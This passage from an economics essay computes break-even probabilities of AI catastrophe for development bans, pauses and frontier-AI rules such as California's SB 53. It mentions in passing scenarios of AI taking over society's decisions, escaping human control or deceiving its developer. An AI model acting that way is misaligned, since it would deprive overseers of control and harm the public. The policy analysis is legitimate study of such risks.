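The cutoff for γ = 2 is easy to work out by hand. If today's consumption is 1, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, so people now have 6 of a possible 7. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, half of it for impatience and half for the 1% annual chance of dying. A constant 7 is then worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall 1/c shrinks as consumption grows, so its total is 1 divided by the discount rate plus the growth rate:

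V₀ = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

V₁ = 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

p* = (341.7 − 325)/341.7 = 4.9%

Even infinite consumption would raise V₁ to only 350 and the cutoff to only 7.1%. Longer lives raise the cutoff much more. If AI also halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5%, V₁ rises to 458 and the cutoff rises to 29%.

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
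|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In later slides, Jones gives the cutoff for γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which matches only the bottom row. The median AI researcher's forecast of 5% is almost exactly the cutoff for γ = 2, so on these numbers developing AI is about as good as not developing it, unless AI also saves lives.

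Longer lives have this effect because the ceiling on welfare limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer can accept some risk of dying from AI if AI might cure the cancer. But this reasoning treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the cutoffs. A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that this equal treatment leads Jones to greatly overvalue options that risk extinction.

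Jones also considers a society that can switch AI off after any number of years. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a constant risk of extinction. Another year breaks even when that risk equals the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption. That value is about 6 today, so the break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should not start. If it is 1% a year and utility is logarithmic, society should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high and the cumulative risk is one in three. At the same annual risk with γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative risk is 4%.

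### Growiec and Prettner's thresholds

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find much lower cutoffs. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Their scenarios depend on four probabilities: that such AI arrives, that it takes over society's main decisions, that its goals are harmful from the start, and that initially good goals cannot adapt to new circumstances. If all four are 50%, the chance of doom is 19%.

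They argue that only a takeover would bring explosive growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. A benevolent planner therefore chooses between 1.75% growth without a takeover and, in their baseline, 30% growth with one. With γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner would develop AI under these conditions:

| Danger | Develop AI only if |
|---|---|
| Everyone may die at the moment of takeover | The chance is below 0.28% |
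| AI may prove impossible to correct and kill everyone 50 years later | The chance is below 1.2% |
| Extinction is certain at a known date | The date is at least 196 years after takeover |
| The annual risk keeps rising as people grow richer | Never |

The 0.28% threshold governs whether to develop AI that will take over, if failure kills everyone at once and success brings rapid growth with no further danger. It is a probability given that a takeover happens, so it is not directly comparable with forecasts that also allow for AI never arriving. (One passage in the paper has 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

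The 1.2% threshold applies to the same choice when the main danger comes later. It is the break-even chance that an initially well-behaved AI cannot be corrected, on top of a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. This threshold is over four times as high as the other because, at a 3% discount rate, a loss 50 years away counts for 22% of its full value. Neither threshold shows how long to wait or how much to spend on safety.

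The planner prefers not to develop the technology if nobody can bring the risk below the relevant threshold. With γ = 2, the limit on immediate risk drops to about 0.001%, so even a 0.003% risk would rule out development. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45%.

The low thresholds depend heavily on an assumption about present consumption. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at a subsistence level of 1, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000, which looks like dollars per person per year. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare when γ is 1.5, so growth can add almost nothing. The same assumption makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, which is twice what this analysis has assumed for a whole life. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption,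 as in Jones, and all their other inputs stay the same, the 0.28% threshold rises to about 16% and the 1.2% threshold to about 68%. The case for refusing AI at a risk of a fraction of a percent is therefore weak.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody can stop development. With logarithmic utility, eliminating a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so this sacrifice only delays reaching any given level of consumption by that long. Growiec and Prettner do not estimate how much safety any amount of money would buy.

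### A pause that removes part of the risk

Both papers mainly compare developing AI now with never developing it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. A pause gives up only some of AI's benefits, so it can be justified by a smaller risk than would justify never developing AI.

In Jones's example with γ = 2, a ten-year pause followed by safe AI lowers the value of the future from 341.7 to 336.2. The forgone benefit C is therefore 5.5, compared with 16.7 for a permanent ban. If the pause removed all of the risk, it would break even at a risk of 1.6%, about a third of the 4.9% for a ban.

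But some risk will probably remain. Let r be the share of the risk that the policy removes, L the value at stake if society develops AI now, and L′ the value still at stake under the policy. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)L = L − C − (1 − r)pL′

which gives

p* = C/(L − (1 − r)L′)

If L′ is close to L, this is the familiar C/(rL). For the ten-year pause, L′ is 281, because people have already enjoyed ten years by the time they face the danger. For the ban, L′ is 325, assuming that any remaining danger is immediate.

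| Share of the risk removed (r) | p* for a ten-year pause | p* for a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 34% |

The last column assumes that a ban loses all of AI's benefits even where it fails to remove the danger. That could happen to a country that stops alone while a rival continues and keeps the gains. But suppose a ban has a 50% chance of stopping AI everywhere and otherwise leaves the world's benefits and risks from AI unchanged. The cutoff then stays at 4.9%, because a failed ban gives up no benefits. The cutoff rises only if the policy gives up benefits without removing a matching share of the danger.

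*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% without a pause, 29% with the best pause by one country, and 6.7% if both pause for 24 months. These figures imply a relative risk reduction, r, of about 61% for the one-country pause and 91% for the joint pause. Both values depend on an assumed scenario, so comparing them is more informative than either value alone.

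A joint pause may not last. Computing power keeps growing while research is on hold, so a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause continues. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to cooperate for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. A ten-year pause would need far cheaper monitoring or some other way to deter cheating.

Waiting is also dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a company risks catastrophe both by training a stronger model and by continuing to use an existing one. A pause postpones the first risk and prolongs the second, so it helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime. If that research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company could spend 7.5 months on safety and then resume development, and customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If the research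 is much less productive, no policy can keep the monthly risk near 1% without delaying AI by more than a year.

### How long to wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the cutoff is 33%.

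Those cutoffs again compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also calculates the best delay when safety work lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but more people die of other causes before it. His assumptions imply that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(λ + m₀)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and λ is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a 10% annual reduction.

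| Annual reduction in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Slow progress on safety favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes the prospect of living for centuries less valuable and usually lengthens the optimal delay. With 10% annual safety progress and a starting risk of 20%, discounting raises the optimal delay from 8 months to 2.6 years.

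Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He adds that the launch date should depend on safety test results, and warns that a badly designed pause could move research to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

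The answer changes greatly if humanity's survival matters more than the survival of people now alive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against other threats to humanity that it could help prevent. The same formula applies, but the annual risk of extinction from those other threats replaces the ordinary death rate. If that risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 0.9%, compared with 19% when using the ordinary death rate.

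Critics have attacked Bostrom's narrower focus. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter predicts that people will quote the calculation to support acceleration even though it omits most of the moral and practical problems. The reply is that concern for existing people is only one part of a fuller moral view. That is a fair defence of the model, but it means that neither the 97% nor the short delays are enough to decide policy.

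### Who receives the gains

Jones's formula also gives a lower break-even risk for richer people. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes $20,000 a year, 6 to someone who consumes $40,000, and 13 to someone who consumes $80,000. If AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, these three people break even at annual extinction risks of 4%, 1.7% and 0.8%. Bostrom similarly finds that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch.

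These comparisons assume that the poor share in the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, considers households that cannot buy shares in the private companies that would profit most from AI. In its main example, AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves these households' share of it, so they consume 25% less. Unless AI brought them some other benefit, such as longer life, they would reject it even if it were perfectly safe.

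Government transfers could change that, and very fast growth would leave enough to compensate the losers even if much of the money were wasted. But the households would have to trust a future government to pay. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks. Their break-even probability could be far higher than that of the people who would bear most of the danger.

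## Safety rules for developers of frontier AI

Most AI safety laws allow development to continue but require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to test those models, publish safety plans or report incidents. These rules cost far less than giving up AI's benefits, so a smaller danger can justify them, but they probably also remove a smaller share of that danger than halting development would.

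### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the first law of its kind in the United States, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

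The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If each death is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, half the limit for property damage.

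The legislature's staff estimated only what the bill would cost the state. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, puts the Justice Department's costs at about $2 million a year for eight staff, plus $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster. It does not estimate developers' costs, the value of the benefits or a break-even figure, and neither does California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill. The Senate analysis repeats the Justice Department's costs for handling incident reports, although by then the bill had given that job to the Office of Emergency Services. OMB's Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, so California had no duty to do more.

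Counting only the state's $2 million cost, the law breaks even against a $1 billion disaster if it lowers the annual probability by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. Including developers' costs could raise that figure a lot. The bill's sponsors argued that its requirements are minimal compared with what large companies already do voluntarily. If they are right, the cost C is low, but the risk reduction r is low too, because it excludes the effect of precautions that companies would have taken anyway. If nine-tenths of the required work would happen without the law, C and r might both fall by nine-tenths, leaving the break-even probability p* unchanged. The law could still be useful by stopping companies from abandoning their voluntary measures later.

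### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), following an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the year before. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the department every quarter. They would then have had to answer questions about their security, safety tests, and who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

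The department estimated that the rule would affect at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would cost $1 million a year. The department classed the rule as "significant" under Executive Order 12866, but the threshold for a full cost-benefit analysis was then $200 million a year. It did not put a value on the benefits or calculate a break-even figure.

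At that price, the rule would break even if it lowered the annual probability of a million deaths by just 1 in 10 million. But reports lower the risk only if officials act on them, so C should include the cost of those actions. If officials responded by imposing security measures that cost $99 million a year, the whole policy would have to lower the probability by 1 in 100,000 to break even. The department also wanted the information to learn which models the defence industry could rely on, and that benefit does not depend on preventing a catastrophe.

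The rule never took effect. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* by Americans for Responsible Innovation. President Trump repealed the underlying order on his first day and paused pending rules. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* does not list the rule among the Commerce Department's completed actions for fiscal year 2025.

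### The EU's AI Act

Before proposing its AI Act, the European Commission compared versions ranging from a voluntary label to requirements for all AI. It preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could add another 2–5%. The summary describes benefits such as lower risks to safety and fundamental rights, but does not quantify them or give a break-even figure.

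If verification doubles the highest compliance cost to €1 billion, the requirements break even when their benefits are worth a little over €2 for each of the European Union's roughly 450 million residents. This simple calculation takes the cost as given and solves for the value of the benefits, like the one that gave $46 per vehicle for rear-view cameras.

The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of regulating frontier developers. The European Commission had in mind high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and facial recognition, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. The full assessment also describes the proposed requirements as already standard for many diligent businesses so, as with SB 53, it is hard to tell what the AI Act adds.

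### One rule, two verdicts

Without an official figure for developers' costs, a break-even calculation has to assume one. Suppose a safety rule costs $50 million a year and halves the risk of an AI disaster. Both numbers are hypothetical. Solving for p* with these values of C and r gives:

| Disaster | Loss (L) | Break-even probability (p*), per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | $500 million | 20% |
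| Property damage at SB 53's limit | $1 billion | 10% |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

Now suppose officials think that a $1 billion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and that a disaster with a million deaths has a 0.01% chance. The first probability is a fifth of its break-even value, so an analyst who considered only that disaster would reject the rule. An analyst who considered only the larger disaster would adopt the rule, because that disaster's probability is ten times its break-even value. The two analysts would reach opposite conclusions even though they agree about the rule's cost and both probabilities.

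The verdicts conflict because each analyst chose a different scenario, the problem OIRA found in the passenger-screening rules. The solution is again to add up the expected losses. If the rule halves every risk, it breaks even when

r(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂) = C

With these probabilities, the smaller disaster has an expected loss of $20 million a year and the larger one $1 billion. The rule prevents half of the total, or $510 million a year, for $50 million, so the second analyst was right to adopt it.

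A rule that fails the break-even test for each disaster separately can also pass when the expected losses are added. The rule breaks even at a total expected loss of $100 million a year. If the smaller disaster has an annual probability of 6% and the larger one 0.0006%, each contributes $60 million, for a total of $120 million.

The two probabilities must not count the same disasters. A disaster that kills a million people also exceeds SB 53's thresholds, so the 2% should cover only disasters of about $1 billion. Because the thresholds are minimums, the average catastrophe the law covers will be worse than the one in the table's $1 billion row. An analyst who wants a single p* for all the catastrophes the law covers should use their average loss, which may depend mostly on a few extreme cases.

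A rule is also unlikely to reduce every risk by the same share. Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents might prevent many ordinary accidents but do little against a model that can evade its developer's control. If the rule halves the smaller risk but removes only 1% of the larger one, it prevents $10 million of expected loss from each, which together is less than the rule costs. Even with the smaller risk halved, it would need to remove at least 4% of the larger one to break even. The result therefore depends on how well the rule works against a kind of disaster that has never happened.

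### Costs that are hard to price

The $50 million covers staff, tests and paperwork. Critics of AI regulation usually worry more about other losses, such as fewer open releases of models, slower innovation and less competition. If H is the annual value of these losses, the rule breaks even when

H* = r₁p₁L₁ + r₂p₂L₂ − C

This is a threshold analysis with the hidden costs, H, as the unknown and the probabilities and effectiveness as given. In the next table, the rule always halves a 2% annual risk of a $1 billion disaster:

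| Annual chance of a million deaths | Share of that risk removed | Total expected benefit per year | Hidden costs that reverse the result (H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | $510 million | $460 million |
| 0.01% | 10% | $110 million | $60 million |
| 0.001% | 50% | $60 million | $10 million |
| 0.01% | 1% | $20 million | None (the rule already fails) |

The largest of these figures, $460 million, is 0.16% of US private investment in AI in 2025, which was about $286 billion. If that investment is worth at least what it cost, a rule that reduced its value by one part in 600 would cost more than $460 million, and the rule would lose its advantage. So a low p* based on compliance costs alone can be misleading.

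The size of H depends on the kind of rule. SB 53 does not forbid anyone from publishing a model's weights, which lets others run and modify the model. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have required developers to install shutdown mechanisms, a requirement that is hard to enforce once other people have copies of the model. SB 1047's hidden costs could have been many times higher than SB 53's, but its effect on the risk could also have been many times larger.

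A rule can give large firms an advantage because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If five companies share the $50 million equally, each pays $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million but only 0.02% for one with sales of $50 billion. Profits that move from a small firm to a large one are not a loss to society as a whole, so H should include only the resulting harm to customers, such as higher prices or fewer new products.

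California's revenue limit is meant to spare smaller companies. Under the AI Act, small firms with high-risk products bear similar costs to large ones, though the Commission promised to help them comply. The Commission argued that an exemption would undermine trust because a small software company can affect millions of people. California's legislators partly agreed and wrote in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. California's exemption lowers H, but it also lowers r if a dangerous model comes from a company below the limit.

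Regulation might speed up innovation. The Commission expected clear rules to make customers more willing to use AI and companies more willing to invest in it. Any such gain would offset some of the cost. Supporters and critics of a rule may disagree about whether to count its effect on innovation as a cost or a benefit, and calculating a break-even figure for H would not resolve the disagreement.

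### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of extinction forecasts to justify restrictions on AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider ways to support such a forecast. One is to extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can infer how often large ones strike from the many small ones they observe, but there is no comparable theory of how technology will progress and how governments will respond.

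The third way is to rely on judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy used for pandemics, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found that they were based on speculation rather than models or special evidence.

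A good record on other questions can't show whose judgment to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better, and under another about a trillion. They also suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about it are more likely to join the field.

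Their objection is political as well as statistical. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A company may act on a hunch about AI, but a government that coerces people owes the public an explanation, especially if the burden is heavy and uneven. Their example is a limit on releasing open models, which would require the people and companies that benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger.

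An advocate of break-even analysis can reply that the government does not need to know the probability. The $50 million rule breaks even when the annual chance of a million deaths is 1 in 100,000. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' about 1 in 2,600. Both are above the threshold, even counting only a million of the deaths extinction would cause. If the rule halves the risk and has no large hidden costs, officials can adopt it without deciding which group is right.

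But the comparison still needs a benchmark that people can reasonably accept. "Above 1 in 100,000" is a weaker claim than "1 in 20,000", but both are claims about the probability of an unprecedented event. Someone who considers both medians guesswork has no reason to believe either claim. Experience may not help, as the imaginary forecasters show, because a record of ordinary forecasts can hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in a million, and the threshold lies between the two. The assumption that the rule halves the risk also needs a public defence.

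Lowering the threshold does not avoid the problem. If the loss is the death of all eight billion people, valued at $10 million each, the same rule breaks even at an annual probability of about 1 in 800 million. Few people would be confident that the risk is lower than that, but the same reasoning would support almost any precaution against almost any extinction scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

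This rejoinder is strongest against expensive restrictions justified only by the risk of extinction, such as a halt to development. It is weaker against a cheap reporting rule that also guards against smaller disasters. Cyberattacks and industrial accidents have happened many times, so officials have some evidence for judging how often an AI model might cause a $1 billion loss, and they can explain that evidence to a sceptic.

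Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In break-even terms, they want a rule's ordinary benefits, B, to cover its cost. If the $50 million rule also brings $40 million a year of ordinary benefits, such as fewer minor accidents, p* for a $1 billion disaster falls from 10% to 2%. If those benefits reach $50 million, p* falls to zero and the rule passes their test. This is a sensible way to find policies that people with different fears can support. But it seems too strict as a requirement for every policy, because it would exclude a rule whose ordinary benefits fell $1 million short of its cost, even if that $1 million bought substantial protection.

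They also believe that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. If so, r is negative and no probability would justify the restrictions. But a reader who commented on the essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and suggests that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. Both points are fair, since a policy that makes sense only if the risk is negligible also depends on an unproven estimate.

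Another commenter argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless for policy. Forecasters rarely say how much safety work they assume, and companies make their models more controllable as an ordinary part of developing a product, so there is no clear picture of AI without any precautions. The commenter's conclusion goes too far, because the right baseline for a new rule is what companies would do without it, not a world without safety work. But forecasters may already assume that governments will pass such rules, in which case their published probabilities understate p.

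### Changes to the rules and their analysis

Two government initiatives from 2025 aim to reduce the cost of AI regulation. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for removing "onerous regulations" and encouraging open models, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposes simplifying how the AI Act takes effect. An Estonian government summary of the Commission's digital proposals forecasts that they will save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

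As with any repeal, a break-even analysis weighs the €5 billion saved against the extra harm that the changes allow. For a disaster that costs €100 billion, the changes would break even if they raised its probability by five percentage points over the period in which the savings accrue. The €5 billion covers several digital laws, so the changes to the AI Act need a separate calculation that uses only their share of the savings.

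In the United States, any major federal AI rule would come under the reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider factors including international standards and how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it, but it doesn't have to consider the law's costs or benefits.

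SB 53 may still improve the evidence on p. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These include cases where a model injures someone after its developer loses control of it, or deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If reporting is complete, catastrophes from loss of control cannot be more frequent than all injuries from loss of control, so the counts would help set an upper limit on p. A low count could show that an expensive rule fails to break even, but it would be weak evidence about dangers that only more capable models pose.

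## How the valuation of harm changes the break-even probability

Incident reports may eventually narrow the dispute over how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a break-even probability also depends on L, the value of the loss. Better forecasts won't settle every disagreement about L, because people who agree about all the probabilities can still disagree about whether to count harm to foreigners or to people who will be born in a thousand years.

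The next table shows how the thresholds for the standard policy, which costs $2 billion a year, change with the loss. Each Δp* is calculated from given values of C and L. The last column also assumes that the policy removes a tenth of the risk. Each death counts as $10 million unless the row gives another value.

| What the loss includes | Loss (L) | Δp*, per year | p* if r is 10%, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
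| One million deaths at $5 million each | $5 trillion | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| One million deaths at $20 million each | $20 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The US population (340 million) | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 170,000 |
| Everyone alive (8.2 billion) | $82 quadrillion | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 4.1 million |
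| Everyone alive and a trillion future people, discounted at 3% a year | $115 quadrillion | 1 in 58 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| Everyone alive and a trillion future people, not discounted | $10 quintillion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 million |

Both thresholds are inversely proportional to L, so valuing the harm a thousand times more highly makes each threshold a thousand times lower. People could realistically disagree by that much about the value of preventing human extinction. An official who counts only living Americans would require the policy to lower the annual risk of extinction by 1 in 1.7 million. Someone who also counts foreigners and a trillion future people would require a reduction of only 1 in 5 billion, which is about 3,000 times smaller. By comparison, the two groups of forecasters in Clancy's analysis of pandemics gave estimates of the extinction risk itself that differed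 by a factor of 143.

Official practice varies much less. Shulman and Thornley report that the US transportation department's 2021 range for the VSL was about $7 million to $16.5 million. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the threshold by a factor of 2.4. Discounting at 7% for ten years, as they do, changes it by another factor of two.

### Future people and discounting

The trillion future people in the table represent 100 million births a year for 10,000 years. At a discount rate of 3%, they count as 3.3 billion people, and births in the next century make up 95% of that total. The discounted threshold is therefore almost the same whether humanity lasts another 200 years or another 10,000. Without discounting, the threshold for the full trillion is almost 90 times lower.

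Agencies discount partly because people are impatient and partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. A person's impatience about her own life seems a poor reason to give less weight to a stranger's death in 2300. The investment argument is better, but nobody would be left to enjoy the returns after an extinction. Martin and Pindyck note that some economists, such as Nicholas Stern, consider it unethical to discount the welfare of future generations at all.

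The break-even probability also depends on whether it is a loss if someone is never born. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) finds no consensus on the social value of having more or fewer people. In its model, deaths in a catastrophe reduce welfare, but so does natural population growth. If preventing births harms nobody, the row for everyone alive applies at any discount rate.

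### Why the VSL is doubtful for large risks

The VSL reflects choices about small risks, and Martin and Pindyck warn that it does not show what people would pay to avoid a high probability of death. They add that the VSL multiplied by a country's population can easily exceed the country's total GDP over the next 40 years. The $82 quadrillion in the table is roughly 700 years of world output.

The figure is still useful for the standard policy because nobody has to pay $82 quadrillion. If 8.2 billion people share the $2 billion cost, each pays 24 cents a year to lower their risk of death by 1 in 41 million. The VSL measures how much people will pay for small reductions in risk like this one.

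The method fails when the reduction in risk is large. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million to each person, and removing a 50% risk is worth $5 million. But Martin and Pindyck estimate that an average American's lifetime consumption is only about $1.6 million. They expect people to be willing to pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. One endangered person may be able to raise that much from others, but this is impossible when everyone is in danger.

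A high initial risk has the opposite effect. Someone who will probably die anyway has little reason to save money, so she will pay more for each percentage point of safety. If money is worthless to her after death, a 50% risk of dying doubles her VSL. A 1% risk raises it by only about 1%, so analysts can ignore the effect for most catastrophes.

The VSL also varies with income. The studies that Martin and Pindyck cite suggest that a 10% higher income raises the VSL by 5% to 6%. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average. If the VSL rises with the square root of income, which roughly fits those studies, a life at the world average is worth about $4 million, and the threshold for extinction rises from 1 in 41 million to 1 in 17 million. If the VSL is proportional to income, the threshold is 1 in 7 million. Many people could not pay at a rate of $10 million, so using that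 figure for everyone is an ethical decision to treat lives equally.

The type of death may matter too. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They think the same applies to starving in a nuclear winter or dying in an engineered pandemic.

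### How a utility function changes the threshold

When analysts multiply the VSL by the reduction in risk, they count every dollar a person gives up equally. With a utility function, losing a dollar matters more as people get poorer. The next table compares the two methods for a policy that removes a one-off risk of death but permanently lowers consumption. As in Jones's work on AI, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

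| Consumption given up | Δp*, simple multiplication | Δp*, γ = 1 | Δp*, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 15% | 38% | None |

The choice of method hardly matters for a sacrifice of 1% of consumption. For a sacrifice of 50%, the threshold with γ = 2 is twice as high as with simple multiplication. At 90%, people with γ = 2 would rather accept certain death than pay, so no reduction in risk is large enough to justify the sacrifice. The choice of method therefore matters for proposals to give up much of the economy's output for safety, but not for the standard policy, which costs less than 0.01% of US GDP.

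The break-even probability also depends on how the utility function treats death. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a woman whose utility from consuming c is −1/c. If her consumption falls from 1 to 0.25, she loses 3 units of utility. If death just cancels the usual 1 unit, dying is a smaller loss than becoming poor. But if death reduces her consumption to zero, the loss is infinite. Martin and Pindyck avoid both results by using the VSL to set the value of a lost life.

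### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The expected loss from a catastrophe can also be infinite even if no one's consumption falls exactly to zero. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can happen if losses grow faster than their probability falls, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman's example is global warming. He guesses that there is about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, based on 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide and an allowance for greenhouse gases that warming would itself release. Nobody has observed such warming, so scientists must infer its probability from limited data, which leaves them unsure exactly how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Allowing for the chance that the spread is wider than it looks gives their forecast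 a "fat tail", in which probability shrinks slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

Suppose welfare is again −1/c, current consumption is 1, and a fall to a tenth of that level has an annual probability of 1 in 1,000. That fall costs 9 units of welfare, a fall to a hundredth costs 99, and each further tenfold fall is about ten times as bad. If each further fall is a twentieth as likely as the one before, it adds about half as much to the expected loss, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each is a fifth as likely, it adds about twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

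In the second case, the average loss L has no limit, so C/(rL) falls towards zero as the analyst includes worse outcomes. Any policy that removes a fixed share of the risk then passes, whatever it costs. An analyst can prevent this by capping the loss:

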